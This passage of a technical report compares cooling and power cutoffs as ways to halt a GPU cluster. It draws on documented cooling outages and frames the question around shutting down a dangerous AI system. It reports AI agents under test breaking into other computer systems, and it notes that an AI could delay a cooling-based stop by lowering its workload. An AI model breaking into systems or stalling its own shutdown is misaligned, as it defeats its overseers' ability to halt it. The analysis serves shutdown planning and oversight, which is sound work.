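That phrase could mean that the servers switched themselves off or that Oracle shut them down. Computer Weekly's *UK heatwave sparks cooling system meltdown in Google's and Oracle's London datacentre* reports that Oracle powered down some equipment to prevent uncontrolled hardware failures. Other machines may also have stopped automatically, but it's unclear from Oracle's public statements how many did.

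Oracle's outage began at 13:10 UTC (14:10 in London), according to its status notice, which is reproduced in BornCity's *Heat wave brings Google and Oracle cloud to its knees in UK* (2022). Computer Weekly and IT Brew report a start around 1 p.m., probably because they read UTC as local time. By 04:57 the next morning, Oracle had restored the cooling and most services, though one product still had problems. IT Brew reports that the outage ended at 11 a.m.

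### How far the London failures apply to GPU clusters

The London failures are useful evidence of how operators respond to overheating, but weaker evidence of how long a modern GPU cluster could run without cooling, because none of the sites was a dense, liquid-cooled AI hall, where the chips would have overheated sooner.

Google's building ran for at least four and a half hours after its cooling first faltered. This case can't be compared directly with the earlier 10 MW example because Google hasn't published the building's heat output, its temperatures or how much cooling remained.

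Google's delay also depended on when people decided to intervene. Without intervention, the servers might have kept working longer, or they might soon have started to throttle. Guy's got much hotter, but staff were already shutting equipment down when the room reached its peak temperature, so that case also doesn't show when servers left alone would have stopped.

Google's engineers powered off servers because the cooling had failed, and this shutdown stopped the work. Operators who had already decided to stop an AI system could power off its servers and wouldn't need to wait for the building to overheat.

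The worst damage occurred at St Thomas', which peaked at 36.2°C and lost much of its storage. Guy's got hotter, reaching 50.3°C, but was operational by the next morning. In an AI cluster, a cooling failure could destroy saved checkpoints while leaving the GPUs intact. New storage would probably be less vulnerable than the aging disks at St Thomas', and checkpoints kept in another building would survive.

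These cases also differ from a sudden pump failure because forecasts can warn of extreme heat several days ahead. A GPU operator could use that time to lower the computing load, test spare cooling equipment or move work elsewhere.

A GPU cluster wouldn't necessarily come back online as soon as its cooling was restored. Restarting a training job from one checkpoint is simpler than reconnecting hundreds of hospital systems, but it still requires working storage, networks and management software. If those took as long to recover as Google's services did, the cluster would stay offline for about 14 hours after the cooling returned.

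## What have cooling failures since 2022 shown?

Since the London heatwave, cooling failures have halted banks, a futures exchange, cloud services and supercomputers. In the two cases with good public records of the timing, heat began to stop computers between one and two hours after the cooling failed. Recovery took from several hours to several days, depending on the service. Neither case involved a liquid-cooled GPU hall.

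### A three-millisecond voltage drop

The most detailed recent account comes from Google Cloud (2026), which lost services on 15 July 2026, US time, in a Dutch data center run by another company. The affected hall held storage systems, servers that customers rent whole, and groups of servers reserved for one customer ("private clouds").

At 01:24 local time on 16 July, the incoming voltage dropped for 3 milliseconds. Breakers then tripped on both of the building's utility feeds. Each feed had a diesel rotary UPS, a spinning machine that supplies power while its diesel engine starts. The one on feed B worked, but the one on feed A had faulty electrical components and never took over. Three rows of computers switched from feed A to feed B, but the third overloaded a breaker and lost power completely.

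The same voltage drop knocked a chiller controller offline, so the chilled-water pumps never got the signal to restart. The chillers still had electricity but shut down because no water was flowing through them. Construction work had left the site without its backup cooling. Staff restored the flow by switching the pumps from automatic to manual control.

| Dutch time, 16 July | What happened |
|---|---|
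| 01:24 | The voltage drops and the chilled-water pumps stop |
| 01:37 | One row of computers loses power |
| 02:05 | Alerts show network switches above 60°C |
| 02:09 | Private clouds start to lose their connections |
| 02:32 | Six storage clusters shut down automatically because of heat |
| 03:29 | The hall reaches 44°C |
| 03:37 | Four more storage machines and the first rented server shut down |
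| 04:00 | Staff start switching off the private clouds' servers and network devices |
| 04:55 | Every machine that staff can still reach is off |
| 06:05 | The cooling has fully recovered |
| 08:55 | All six storage clusters are working |
| 11:36 | All private clouds are working |
| 17:42 | The last rented servers are working |

The first time heat clearly stopped computers was 02:32, 68 minutes after the voltage drop. Google dates the start of the disruption to 01:39, two minutes after the third row lost power, so the earliest problems were probably electrical. The lost connections at 02:09 could have come from heat or electrical problems.

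The six storage clusters shut down nearly an hour before the hall reached 44°C, Google's stated limit for safe operation. They may have been in a hotter part of the room or had a lower temperature limit than the servers. In either case, the hall's temperature was a poor guide to when particular machines would stop.

Google told customers during the outage that it had shut down the storage clusters to protect them. Its final report instead lists an automatic shutdown, and is probably more accurate because Google wrote it after an investigation. Staff did switch off many of the remaining machines, but only those they could still reach over the network. Google aims to improve the automatic shutdown of its private clouds during rapid overheating by October 2026.

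Google gives the total disruption as 14 hours 55 minutes, which would mean it ended at 16:34. Its detailed timeline continues until 17:42, or just over 16 hours in total. Google counts 24 private clouds and 29 customers across the two server-rental services, but doesn't say what share of the building's machines stopped.

### Too few chillers in Sydney

A voltage dip also stopped chillers at a Microsoft campus in Sydney, at 18:41 on 30 August 2023, after lightning struck electrical equipment 18 miles away. DatacenterDynamics' *Staffing levels* quotes Microsoft's review, which states that some chillers restarted by themselves but 13 needed a manual restart. Technicians had to go onto the roofs, one building at a time. By the time they reached the last five chillers, the water was too hot for them to restart.

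Those five chillers were cooling two data halls, which had two more on standby, according to Microsoft's preliminary review, as described in iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus*. The dip stopped all five, and only one standby chiller worked. The halls needed at least four chillers, so they had about a quarter of the minimum cooling. The one working chiller probably delayed the first computer failures.

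Brent Ozar's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* (2023) reproduces a timeline in which monitors first reported storage and database failures at 20:30, 1 hour 49 minutes after the dip. *Operational Incident beginning 20:40 on Wed 30 Aug 2023* (2023), by Global-Roam, a software company and customer, supports that time, putting the first effects on the company's own systems at about 20:40.

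Some equipment shut down automatically as the halls got hotter. At 21:34, staff decided to shut down the rest remotely. This removed enough heat for the water to cool, and the chillers restarted at 22:12.

Microsoft at first said its night team of three was too small and temporarily increased it to seven. In a later review, it concluded that three people would have been enough if they had started with the chillers serving the heaviest computing load. Microsoft also changed the software so that the chillers would restart without anyone going to the roof.

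Accounts of the outage's length vary because they use different start and end points. Information Age's *Microsoft outage worsened by staff shortage* gives about 46 hours, counted from the voltage dip. According to Microsoft, the vast majority of services were working by 08:40 the next morning, about 12 hours after the first failures. The last services didn't fully recover until 06:00 on 4 September.

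### Two failures that began with routine work

In Singapore, cooling failed during a planned upgrade on 14 October 2023 at a data center run by Equinix, which rents space to other companies. BusinessToday's *DBS, Citibank outage due to cooling system technical issue at data centre* (2023) reports Equinix's statement that temperatures rose in some halls. According to NTU's *Disruptions to critical services highlight urgent need to dig deep*, Equinix later blamed a contractor for sending an incorrect signal that closed valves on the chilled-water buffer tanks and reduced the flow to the cooling system.

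The heat shut down systems at two banks, DBS and Citibank. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, estimated that up to 810,000 attempts to use the banks' online services failed between 14:54 and 04:47 the next morning, and that about 2.5 million payments and cash-machine transactions couldn't go through (Mondo Visione, *Oral Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On Banking Services Disruption*, 2023).

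MAS didn't say when the cooling failed, so the time between that failure and the first loss of computing is unknown. It said the temperature caused the systems to shut down, which suggests that automatic protection turned them off, but staff could also have switched off some of them.

Both banks tried to move to backup data centers, but a network configuration error hampered DBS, and Citibank had connection problems. Citibank's services began to return about 4 hours after the first failures, and DBS's after about 5½ hours. MAS requires banks to be able to restore critical systems within 4 hours. Both banks had rehearsed the move every year without finding either fault.

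In November 2025, staff and contractors at CyrusOne's data center in Aurora, Illinois, near Chicago, didn't follow the standard procedure for draining cooling towers before a freeze, CyrusOne told Bloomberg (*CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says*, 2025). The cooling system became overloaded, and the markets of CME Group, a large operator of futures exchanges, went down for more than 10 hours.

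Carrier Management (2025) republished a later Bloomberg story that draws on a confidential report about the failure. Workers had switched the towers to a cold-weather mode the day before Thanksgiving, and their first attempts to fix the overheating made it worse. The site was about 20 years old, and some of its critical functions weren't automated. CME had a backup data center near New York but decided against the complicated process of moving there.

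Neither account gives the time when temperatures began to rise, so it's impossible to tell whether the computers kept running for minutes or hours, or whether staff switched any of them off. CyrusOne has since installed more backup cooling, according to a company statement that Dey reported for Reuters.

### Failures in liquid-cooled clusters

No published account of a cooling failure in a liquid-cooled GPU or supercomputer hall appears to give a usable timeline, which would need to include at least when cooling failed and when the chips slowed or stopped. Two cases give some idea of the scale of such failures and how long recovery takes.

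The first is Setonix, a supercomputer in Western Australia. Pawsey's *Cooling Unit (CDU) 1 has failed in Setonix* (2025) reports that the failure of one coolant distribution unit (CDU) took every computer in three racks offline. Setonix lost about half its GPU capacity and about a third of its CPU capacity. This is direct evidence that the failure of one piece of cooling equipment can shut down much of a cluster, but the share lost depends on the layout. A cluster with hundreds of racks and many CDUs would lose a much smaller share if one CDU failed.

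Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which maintains the machine, had the racks running again by the evening of 2 September 2025, and all but one of the computers passed their tests. The CDU failed again the next morning. HPE then found no pressure in the expansion tank, which absorbs changes in the coolant's volume and helps keep its pressure steady. After HPE pumped the tank up to 18 pounds per square inch (about 1.2 bar), the CDU ran through the following night. The low pressure was probably the cause, though Pawsey still planned to ask HPE for an incident report. Pawsey didn't report in its notices how long the chips ran without cooling or what switched them off.

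The second case is much closer to the dense GPU clusters this report covers. In early 2026, winter weather disrupted liquid-cooling equipment at the Abilene, Texas, campus that Oracle operates for OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled* reports that several buildings went offline for multiple days. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* also describes a multi-day outage and says it damaged relations between OpenAI and Crusoe, the campus's developer.

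It isn't clear how much AI work stopped. Only two of the eight planned buildings were running training and inference on GB200 racks when Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI scrap planned 600MW Abilene expansion* was published, so the "several buildings" may include some that weren't yet in regular use. The reports don't cover which equipment failed, how quickly the racks stopped or whether staff shut them down first.

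Two smaller clusters had cooling problems in early 2026 that gave staff time to plan. *KVM@TACC H100 GPU urgent maintenance, Feb. 19 2026* (Hammock, 2026) gave users three days' notice that staff would power off servers with H100 GPUs for urgent work on their rack's liquid cooling. *Scheduling paused on Gautschi CPU cluster due to cooling leak* (Purdue RCAC, 2026) describes a half-hour window in which staff shut down water-cooled computers while they dealt with a leak. In both cases, staff turned the machines off instead of waiting for heat to stop them.

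### How the cases compare

The outage lengths below run from the first loss of computing until services recovered. Those for the Netherlands include the early disruption that a power failure probably caused.

| Case | Trigger | Time from trigger to first heat-related loss | Share of machines lost | What stopped them | Length of outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 2026 | 3 ms voltage drop | 68 minutes | Not published | Automatic protection, then staff | 15 to 16 hours for the last services |
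| Sydney, 2023 | Voltage dip from lightning | 1 hour 49 minutes | Two data halls, percentage not published | Automatic protection, then staff | About 12 hours for most services, over 4 days for the last |
| Singapore, 2023 | Contractor's error during an upgrade | Not published | Not published | Heat, probably through automatic protection | About 14 hours |
| Chicago, 2025 | Mistake in preparing cooling towers for winter | Not published | Not published | Not published | More than 10 hours |
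| Setonix, 2025 | CDU failure, probably from lost pressure | Not published | About half of GPU capacity | Not published | Not published |
| Abilene, 2026 | Winter weather | Not published | Several buildings | Not published | Several days |

### How often electrical trouble comes first

Electrical disturbances started a large minority of the failures with a known cause, including those in Sydney and the Netherlands and two others. One of the others was in Microsoft's Southeast Asia region, where a power surge on 7 February 2023 tripped every chiller at one data center, according to a Microsoft notice reproduced in IsDown's *Outage in Microsoft Azure* (2023). Staff then powered down computers, storage and network equipment to prevent damage.

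On 29 August 2025, a UPS failed inside the building at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. The failure cut power to as many as 80 racks and led all the chillers and water pumps to shut down. Staff began switching off other computers to reduce the heat. The laboratory's *Time Meeting 9-02-2025* (2025) notes that the site had three sets of chillers and pumps, each on a different UPS. Four days later, staff still didn't know why all three sets had stopped.

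Four of the nine failures were electrical, if the London failures of July 2022 count as one event. Weather caused the failures in London and Abilene, human error caused those in Singapore and Chicago, and equipment failed at Setonix. Nine cases are too few to estimate how often each cause occurs, but they show that electrical problems recur.

This is to be expected because a voltage disturbance can reach all of a site's chillers at once, so the spares may fail along with those in use, whereas a worn-out pump normally fails alone. If only the computers have a UPS, they also keep producing heat after the chillers have stopped. A UPS can itself cause the problem, as one did at Brookhaven.

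Electrical failures also make the timing harder to interpret. Some computers at Brookhaven and in the Netherlands lost power directly, so only part of each outage is evidence about the effects of heat.

### Why recovery takes longer than the halt

Recovery took several times as long as the halt in each case with enough timing data to compare the two. In the table, the halt runs from the first cooling trouble to either the decision to shut down or the end of the shutdown, depending on what the company published. Recovery runs from that point until most or all services were working.

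| Case | Halt | Recovery | Recovery divided by halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, London | 5 hours 35 minutes | 18 hours 23 minutes | 3.3 |
| Google, Netherlands | 3 hours 31 minutes | 12 hours 47 minutes | 3.6 |
| Microsoft, Sydney | 2 hours 53 minutes | 11 hours 6 minutes | 3.8 |

The similar ratios are probably a coincidence, because the companies chose different end points. Sydney's ratio would rise to about 36 if the end point were the recovery of its last service. A liquid-cooled hall that stopped in one minute would also have a very high ratio, even if it recovered as quickly as these did.

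Repairing the cooling took only part of the recovery time. In Sydney, the halls were back at a normal temperature by 23:30 and all the equipment had power by 01:10, but most services didn't recover until 08:40. Heat had damaged some storage hardware. Because the affected machines wouldn't start, staff couldn't run diagnostics and had to remove and refit components one at a time to find the faulty ones. They also had to put some faulty parts back temporarily to recover all the data.

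Software problems caused further delays. A group of machines hosting more than 250,000 databases failed after the storage had recovered, and Microsoft had no well-tested tools for moving databases out of a failed group. An automated repair system also marked some healthy machines as unhealthy.

In the Netherlands, Google had the first storage cluster working about an hour after the cooling returned. The rented servers took far longer. Staff began restarting the first customer's server at 08:23 and the last at 15:32. Google's planned improvements include having more people available during major failures.

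Research clusters can recover faster. One cluster at the University of Wisconsin's computing center, CHTC, had two cooling outages in two months. CHTC's *Cooling outage impacting HPC cluster* (2026) reports that the first took many machines down on the night of 17 June. Nearly all were back by the afternoon of 19 June. *Down nodes due to cooling outage* (2026) reports that most of the machines were down on the morning of 18 August, and that staff restored all the affected machines within six hours of announcing the problem. CHTC doesn't say how it cools these computers, but an AI training cluster's recovery may be more like theirs than like the recovery of thousands of customers' databases.

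A long recovery doesn't guarantee that an AI system would stay off for long. The recovery times count until all or nearly all machines are working, but a system that can run on part of the hardware could return much earlier. It could also move to another site, as the Singapore banks tried to do. The banks ran into faults at their backup sites, but another operator might not.

### Failures that never became outages

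These cases are a selected sample. If spare chillers start, or a storage tank lasts until the main chillers return, customers notice nothing and the operator has little reason to publish a report. The published cases therefore make cooling look less reliable than it is, and can't show what proportion of cooling failures stop computers.

The Sydney outage is a rare case in which some of the successful recoveries were made public. In a Microsoft retrospective quoted by DatacenterDynamics, Michael Hughes, who runs the company's data center operations in the region, said that the voltage trouble had affected 20 chillers. Thirteen needed a manual restart, so the other seven apparently restarted by themselves. Staff restarted eight of the 13 in time, and the other five led to the shutdown of the two halls. If those five had also restarted in time, the public would probably have heard nothing about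 the other 15.

This selection also affects both patterns. Electrical disturbances may be overrepresented because they can disable the main and spare equipment together, while ordinary pump failures often go unnoticed because of redundancy. Long recoveries may also be overrepresented because brief interruptions attract less attention and are less likely to be reported in detail.

In the reported outages, computers probably stopped sooner after cooling failed than they would in an average hall of the same kind. A hall with more water or spare cooling is more likely to keep running until staff fix the fault, and then it has no outage to report. For liquid-cooled AI halls, the lack of reports is a bigger problem than this bias. Oracle, OpenAI and Crusoe don't appear to have published a technical account of the Abilene failure, the only known case at a large GB200 site.

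## Is losing cooling faster than losing power?

Losing cooling stops a GPU cluster more slowly than cutting the power at the racks, which stops the chips in a fraction of a second. But it can stop the cluster sooner than losing the grid supply, because batteries and generators may keep the computers running for hours or days after the grid fails. In practice, people often take longer to act than the hardware takes to respond.

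### Time to act and time to stop

The time needed to halt a cluster has two parts:

t_total = t_act + t_hardware

The time to act, t_act, runs from the decision until someone sends the command, opens the switch or stops the pump. The hardware time, t_hardware, runs from then until the chips stop computing. When equipment fails by accident, only the hardware time counts.

The table gives both parts for the earlier example of a 10 MW liquid-cooled hall at full load, with 50 cubic meters of water in its facility loop.

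| Event | What takes time beforehand | Hardware time |
|---|---|---|
| Software stop | Finding every copy of the AI system and sending the command | Seconds, or minutes if the operator saves a checkpoint |
| Disconnection at the racks | Reaching the switches, in person or remotely | Under a second, unless the racks contain batteries |
| Loss of grid supply | Getting the utility to disconnect the site | Almost none without backup power, possibly under a minute if the pumps lack batteries, otherwise hours or days |
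| Loss of coolant flow | Reaching the pump controls | Seconds to half a minute until the chips slow down, probably about a minute until they shut down |
| Loss of heat rejection | Reaching the controls of the chillers or outdoor coolers | About 2 to 9 minutes until the chips slow down, possibly more than half an hour longer until they shut down |

The half hour in the last row comes from throttling. The 1,000 W chip in the earlier example starts to throttle when its coolant reaches 67°C. If every chip in the hall then drops to a fifth of its normal power, the hall gives off 2 MW, and the water takes about 105 seconds to warm by each degree. The chip also runs only 4 degrees hotter than its coolant instead of 20. If it shuts down at 92°C, the coolant has to reach 88°C first, which takes another 37 minutes. Other equipment would probably trip before then, because these loops normally run far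 below 88°C. Even so, losing heat rejection is a slow and uncertain way to stop a cluster completely.

Deciding on a shutdown and carrying it out can take much longer than any of this. In the London heatwave, Google took about three and a half hours to decide to power down its building, and Guy's Hospital took 76 minutes to begin its shutdown. An emergency stop should take less time, since the staff in both cases were trying to keep the computers running. But in the Netherlands in 2026, even after deciding to switch off the machines they could still reach, Google's staff needed 55 minutes to do it.

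In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, AI agents under test broke into other computer systems. OpenAI used software measures to contain it, stopping the evaluations soon after an alert on 19 July and reporting the main model family's workloads shut down by 23 July. A software stop takes effect quickly on each machine, but the operator has to know which machines to stop.

### Disconnecting the racks

A rack's power supplies contain capacitors, which smooth the current and store a small amount of energy. A GB300 rack at 135 kW uses 135 kilojoules (kJ) a second, so 5 kJ of stored energy would run it for less than 0.04 seconds after a power cut. The voltage then falls too low for the transistors to switch, and computing stops. If the coolant stopped instead, the example chip would take 6.6 seconds just to start throttling.

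Disconnecting the racks also removes the source of the heat, so the hardware cools down. A training job loses the work done since its last checkpoint, as it would in a thermal shutdown.

The operator has to disconnect the power in the right place, because opening a switch between the grid and the UPS only puts the computers on battery power. Some operators now also install energy storage closer to the chips to absorb the sudden power surges that AI work causes. In a survey by the analyst firm 451 Research, where respondents could evidently choose more than one location, 54% placed such storage at the power supply unit, 41% at the server and 37% at the input to the UPS.

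Much of this equipment may power a rack for only a moment, but a 1 kilowatt-hour (kWh) battery could run a GB300 rack for about 27 seconds. If the rack contained a battery that size, cutting off outside power could take about as long to stop the chips as stopping their coolant. To stop the chips immediately, the operator would also need to switch off the battery.

### When the grid fails

The UPS usually keeps the computers running through a grid failure, but not the cooling. Davis and Bizo add that the generators can take up to a minute to start, and the cooling equipment begins to restart only after that. An air-cooled hall gets warmer in that minute, though not enough to affect the computers. GPUs on cold plates may have only a few seconds before the heat affects them.

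Meanwhile, the batteries keep the chips running and producing heat. If the example chip lost its coolant flow when the grid failed, and throttling then cut its power to 200 W, it would shut down after roughly 27 seconds.

Estimates of how soon the pumps would restart differ. In Dickens's timeline, chilled water flows again after 30 seconds, but Vertiv claims that a generator needs longer than that to respond. On Dickens's timeline, coolant would return about when the chip shut down, and on Vertiv's or Davis and Bizo's, it could return too late. The calculation is too rough to resolve a difference of a few seconds, but it shows that a grid failure could overheat a liquid-cooled cluster and stop it while its computers still had power.

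A stop like this may be short. Once the generators are running the pumps, staff can restart the GPUs, although the chillers may need another 4 to 15 minutes to recover. The cluster can then run as long as the generators have fuel. Sites commonly store at least 12 hours' worth and can have more delivered.

If the generators fail to start, the computers run until the UPS batteries are empty or the computers overheat. The batteries typically last several minutes, and that may get shorter. The *2025 Data Center Energy Storage Industry Insights Report*, a survey by the battery manufacturer ZincFive, found that 37% of respondents expected backup times to decrease, up from 26% the year before. Another 31% expected no change. Shorter backup times would make little difference at a site whose generators start reliably.

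### AI sites without backup power

Some large AI sites don't protect their GPUs from a grid failure. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a site near Atlanta where the company relies on a dependable grid connection instead of on-site generators, UPS systems and duplicate power wiring for the GPUs. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) estimates that the site's computers have 636 MW of power, so some of the largest clusters use this design, not just small research machines.

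Microsoft says the site can achieve 99.99% availability (about 53 minutes of downtime a year) at the cost of 99.9% availability (about 8.8 hours). A company training a model may accept some interruptions because it can restart from a checkpoint, and leaving out backup equipment saves money and construction time.

Losing grid power at such a site should stop the GPUs almost as fast as disconnecting the racks, though the on-site energy storage Microsoft mentions for smoothing changes in the GPUs' power use might keep some of them running briefly. NVIDIA's site template, which has no UPS for the GPUs, would give a similar result. In these designs, a cooling failure would not stop the GPUs faster than a grid failure.

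Other sites may become less dependent on the grid. Google Cloud's *Agile AI architectures* describes the company's interest in battery storage and microgrids, which are local networks that can connect a site's own power sources to its equipment. If a microgrid alone could supply the whole cluster, disconnecting the grid wouldn't stop the computers or their cooling.

| Backup at the site | What a grid failure probably does |
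|---|---|
| None for the GPUs | Stops them almost at once |
| UPS for the computers only, plus generators | Slows liquid-cooled GPUs within seconds and may shut them down, but staff can soon restart them |
| UPS for the computers and pumps, plus generators | Causes no immediate interruption, but the GPUs may overheat if the chillers restart slowly |
| The same, with a large enough thermal storage tank | Causes no interruption while the generators have fuel |
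| UPS for the computers and pumps, but the generators fail | Stops the GPUs within minutes, when the batteries run out or the water gets too hot |

### Why pumps get batteries and chillers get tanks

Pumps, fans and chillers all run on electricity, so withdrawing cooling usually means cutting power to a different set of machines. Keeping all of them on batteries would be expensive. Talib (2026) notes in *Rethinking thermal storage as a capacity tool*, an Uptime Institute briefing, that mechanical equipment at its peak can need more than 30% as much power as the computers. In a 10 MW hall, that would be over 3 MW.

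The pumps in the CDUs need much less power. Vertiv says one of its UPS units, rated at 90 to 120 kilovolt-amperes, can support the CDUs for 4 MW of cooling. A kilovolt-ampere is at most a kilowatt of usable power, so the pumps' backup is about 2% to 3% of the heat they carry. At that ratio, supporting the CDUs in a 10 MW hall for 10 minutes would take at most about 50 kWh of batteries, compared with 500 kWh to run 3 MW of cooling equipment for the same time.

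It therefore makes sense to put the pumps on batteries and use a tank of cold water until the chillers restart. Davis and Bizo say definitions of continuous cooling tend to include chilled-water storage, with backup power for pumps and fans. But those definitions were written for air cooling. For liquid-cooled racks, they would also have to include backup power for the CDUs, because a tank can't cool a chip if the chip-side loop has stopped.

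Connecting the pumps to the computers' existing UPS can cause problems. Vertiv says a pump motor can draw 1.2 to 1.5 times its normal current when it starts, which may trip a UPS designed for computers. Pump drives can also shut down during brief drops in voltage.

The kind of storage also affects how quickly backup cooling starts. According to Talib, tanks of chilled water can supply cooling almost immediately, which suits them to emergencies. Ice stores about 3.5 times as much cooling in the same volume, but takes 12 to 15 minutes to bring the water to the right temperature. The example hall's chips could start throttling within 9 minutes, so ice alone couldn't protect them.

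Warm-water cooling can make a tank less effective. Talib notes that when a site runs its facility water at 17°C or above, the temperature difference between the stored water and the water returning from the computers is often smaller, so the tank has to be larger to provide the same cooling.

Batteries for the pumps and a tank of chilled water can keep the cooling running almost as long as the computers after a grid failure. With the pumps running, the chips have minutes instead of seconds before they overheat, and a large enough tank provides cooling until the chillers restart.

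An operator could still deliberately turn off the cooling despite these protections, and the chips would overheat within seconds of losing coolant flow. But a general power cut would no longer cause overheating by accident, and an operator who wanted to cause it would have to turn off the protected pumps too.

### How common backup cooling is

Google has published the clearest large-scale example of battery-backed liquid cooling. *Evolution of Google's IT Liquid Cooling* (Padilla and Iyengar, 2025) describes a UPS rack that supplies backup power to the coolant distribution unit (CDU). Each CDU rack contains six units with their own pumps and heat exchangers, and needs only five to reach its rated capacity. By the end of 2024, Google had more than 1 gigawatt of liquid-cooled equipment, much of it for its own AI chips, TPUs.

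Padilla and Iyengar report 99.999% uptime for this equipment every year since 2020, or about 5 minutes of downtime a year on average. The figure comes from Google and covers its whole fleet, so a single hall could have been down for hours without changing it much. Still, it suggests that an ordinary pump fault or power cut rarely stops Google's liquid-cooled machines.

Other companies may adopt parts of the design. Google has published the specification for its next CDU, and Google Cloud lists seven suppliers that have demonstrated equipment based on it. One of them, Boyd (2025), describes a 2 MW unit with fully redundant power feeds for each pump circuit. A second feed protects a pump from a broken cable or switch, but a grid failure can cut both feeds if neither is backed by a battery or a running generator.

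Equinix and NTT Global Data Centers also describe redundant cooling, but neither description establishes that the pumps run on batteries. Equinix's *The Infrastructure Behind AI* (2026) says that CDUs typically have spare pumps or redundant power connections, and that buildings may have spare CDUs. NTT, which has more than 200 MW of liquid-cooled capacity in the United States, told the trade publication DCD that it uses spare CDUs and two coolant loops, and that it had not had a major failure.

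Vertiv claims that most liquid-cooling systems have no dedicated backup power. It gives no survey data and has a product to sell, but the claim fits Davis and Bizo's account of older practice. However, their account dates from 2023, before most of today's densest AI halls opened.

Recent industry advice favors protecting cooling from power disturbances. Data Centre Review's *Trend Report* describes backup power for pumps, CDUs and controls as critical for keeping dense racks running during them. Honeywell markets a thermal storage product, the *Thermal Response Module*, for the same purpose, saying that liquid-cooled halls warm too quickly to wait for a chiller restart. Advice and product launches are weak evidence of what operators have installed, and Talib says adoption of thermal storage in data centers has so far been limited.

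No published survey appears to give the share of liquid-cooled halls with battery-backed pumps. Uptime Institute's *2026 Cooling Systems Survey* (2026) had 1,034 responses and focuses on adoption of direct liquid cooling. The previous year's survey (Uptime Institute, 2025) found that many operators saw a lack of standards as a major barrier to liquid cooling. Most still relied on air cooling, so an average for all data centers would reveal little about large GPU clusters.

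AI companies also have a reason to leave the protection out. Jacqueline Davis, the Uptime analyst, told DCD that an interrupted training job doesn't usually cause an immediate loss of service or revenue. She suggested that operators who need high availability might do better with software that moves work to another server or rack than with more pumps and pipes. A cluster that serves users may have stronger cooling protection than one used only for training, even if both contain the same GPUs.

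### Who is trying to stop the system

If the operator is cooperative and still controls its software, a software stop is the best first step. The operator can save a checkpoint if that is safe, end the work, and then disconnect the racks so that nothing restarts. The cooling should stay on throughout, because turning it off would add a delay and risk damaging the hardware without making the stop any more certain.

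An operator who has lost control of the software but still has staff on site can have them disconnect the racks from power by hand. If the staff need 10 minutes to reach either the power switches or the pump controls, disconnecting the racks would stop the chips at about 10 minutes, and stopping the coolant would stop them at about 11. Turning off only the chillers would take at least 12 minutes to slow the chips and might take more than 50 to shut them down. Disconnection is also easier to verify, because a chip without power can't compute, while a hot chip may only have slowed down.

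Stopping the cooling could be faster than cutting power if the operator could reach the pumps sooner than the power switches. For example, the servers' management software might be compromised while the building's control system was still secure and let staff stop the pumps remotely. If that took one minute, busy GPUs would probably shut down about a minute later, eight minutes before anyone reached the racks.

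This advantage would disappear if the same building controls could also disconnect the racks. The AI system might also gain time by reducing its workload, since a lightly loaded chip heats up much more slowly. If every machine had to stop, staff would still have to go to the racks and disconnect them.

A lawful authority with no access to the building would have fewer choices, because the pumps, the chillers and the racks' power switches are inside the site. It could ask the utility to disconnect the grid supply, if it had the legal power to do so. That would stop a site without backup almost immediately. At a site with batteries for the computers but not the pumps, heat might stop the GPUs within a minute, though the operator could restart them on generator power. A well-protected site could keep running until its generators ran out of fuel.

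Cutting off the water would take at least 12 hours to stop a site with cooling towers and a typical water reserve, and would barely affect a site with dry coolers. If the authority could get in within two hours, it would stop a well-protected site sooner by sending people to disconnect the racks than by cutting off the water or power from outside.

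## Can cooling be withdrawn more selectively than power, and by whom?

Cooling is usually a less selective way to stop GPUs than power. Turning off a coolant loop can stop the GPUs and leave storage and most networking on, but so can switching off the GPU racks, and staff can also switch off a single server. Landlords and utilities control larger parts of a site, so a shutoff by either would usually affect more machines. A Texas law lets utilities disconnect large sites from the grid during power shortages, but it has no similar provision for cooling.

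### How many machines each control affects

A site with five halls like the 10 MW hall in the earlier examples, each with 74 GB300 racks, would have 370 racks and 26,640 GPUs. The table shows how many GPUs would lose cooling or power at each level if there were no spare equipment.

| Cooling equipment | Power equipment | GPUs affected | Share of the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| | One server tray | 4 | 0.02% |
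| A CDU built into one rack | One rack's supply | 72 | 0.3% |
| | A circuit for a row of 10 racks | 720 | 2.7% |
| A 2 MW CDU shared by 16 racks | | 1,152 | 4.3% |
| A facility loop for one hall | The feeds to one hall | 5,328 | 20% |
| A plant for all five halls | The grid connection, with no backup power | 26,640 | 100% |

The 10-rack row and the single plant are assumptions, and real layouts vary. Davis and Bizo describe both CDUs that serve one rack and have no spare and central CDUs that serve several racks and have backups. At Setonix, one CDU served about half of the machine's GPU capacity.

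Power can be withdrawn more selectively than cooling. Staff can switch off a tray with four GPUs while the rest of the rack keeps running. But according to Davis and Bizo, staff who need to isolate and repair a coolant leak will probably have to shut down every computer on the affected loop. Avoiding that takes extra valves and duplicate pipes, which manufacturers don't always offer.

Redundancy makes it harder to stop a small group of machines by cutting either cooling or power. Google's CDU racks each include a spare unit, so turning off one unit has no effect. Data centers commonly give each rack two independent power distribution units, and the rack keeps running until staff turn off both.

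### Does a cooling cut spare storage and networking?

In most respects, stopping the chip-side loop is more selective than cutting power. Storage servers in separate air-cooled racks would keep working, and so would the switches that connect the racks. But a Vera Rubin rack would also lose its own switches, because the same coolant runs through its switch trays.

The answer changes if the whole cooling plant stops. Davis and Bizo note that liquid-cooled and air-cooled equipment can share a chilled-water loop, and NVIDIA's site template has a shared plant. Stopping a shared plant to halt GPUs could therefore disable storage while the GPUs were still running. In the Dutch outage of 2026, the heat affected storage first.

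Some sites may have a warm-water loop for the GPUs and a separate, colder one for the air handlers. Turning off only the warm loop would leave the storage cooled. But GPU racks and storage racks also have separate power connections, so staff can cut power to the GPU racks alone, however the pipes are arranged.

Withdrawing cooling is selective in one way that cutting power is not, because the busiest chips overheat first, as they did in the Binghamton test. On a shared loop, a large AI job would slow down before lightly used machines did. But the effect depends on how much heat a machine produces, not on what it is computing. Another customer's weather simulation would slow down just as fast, and an AI system that reduced its own workload could keep running longer than either.

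Withdrawing either cooling or power affects every program on a GPU. If a dangerous system shares its hardware with a hospital's software, only a software command can stop the dangerous system and leave the hospital's software running.

### False alarms and bystanders

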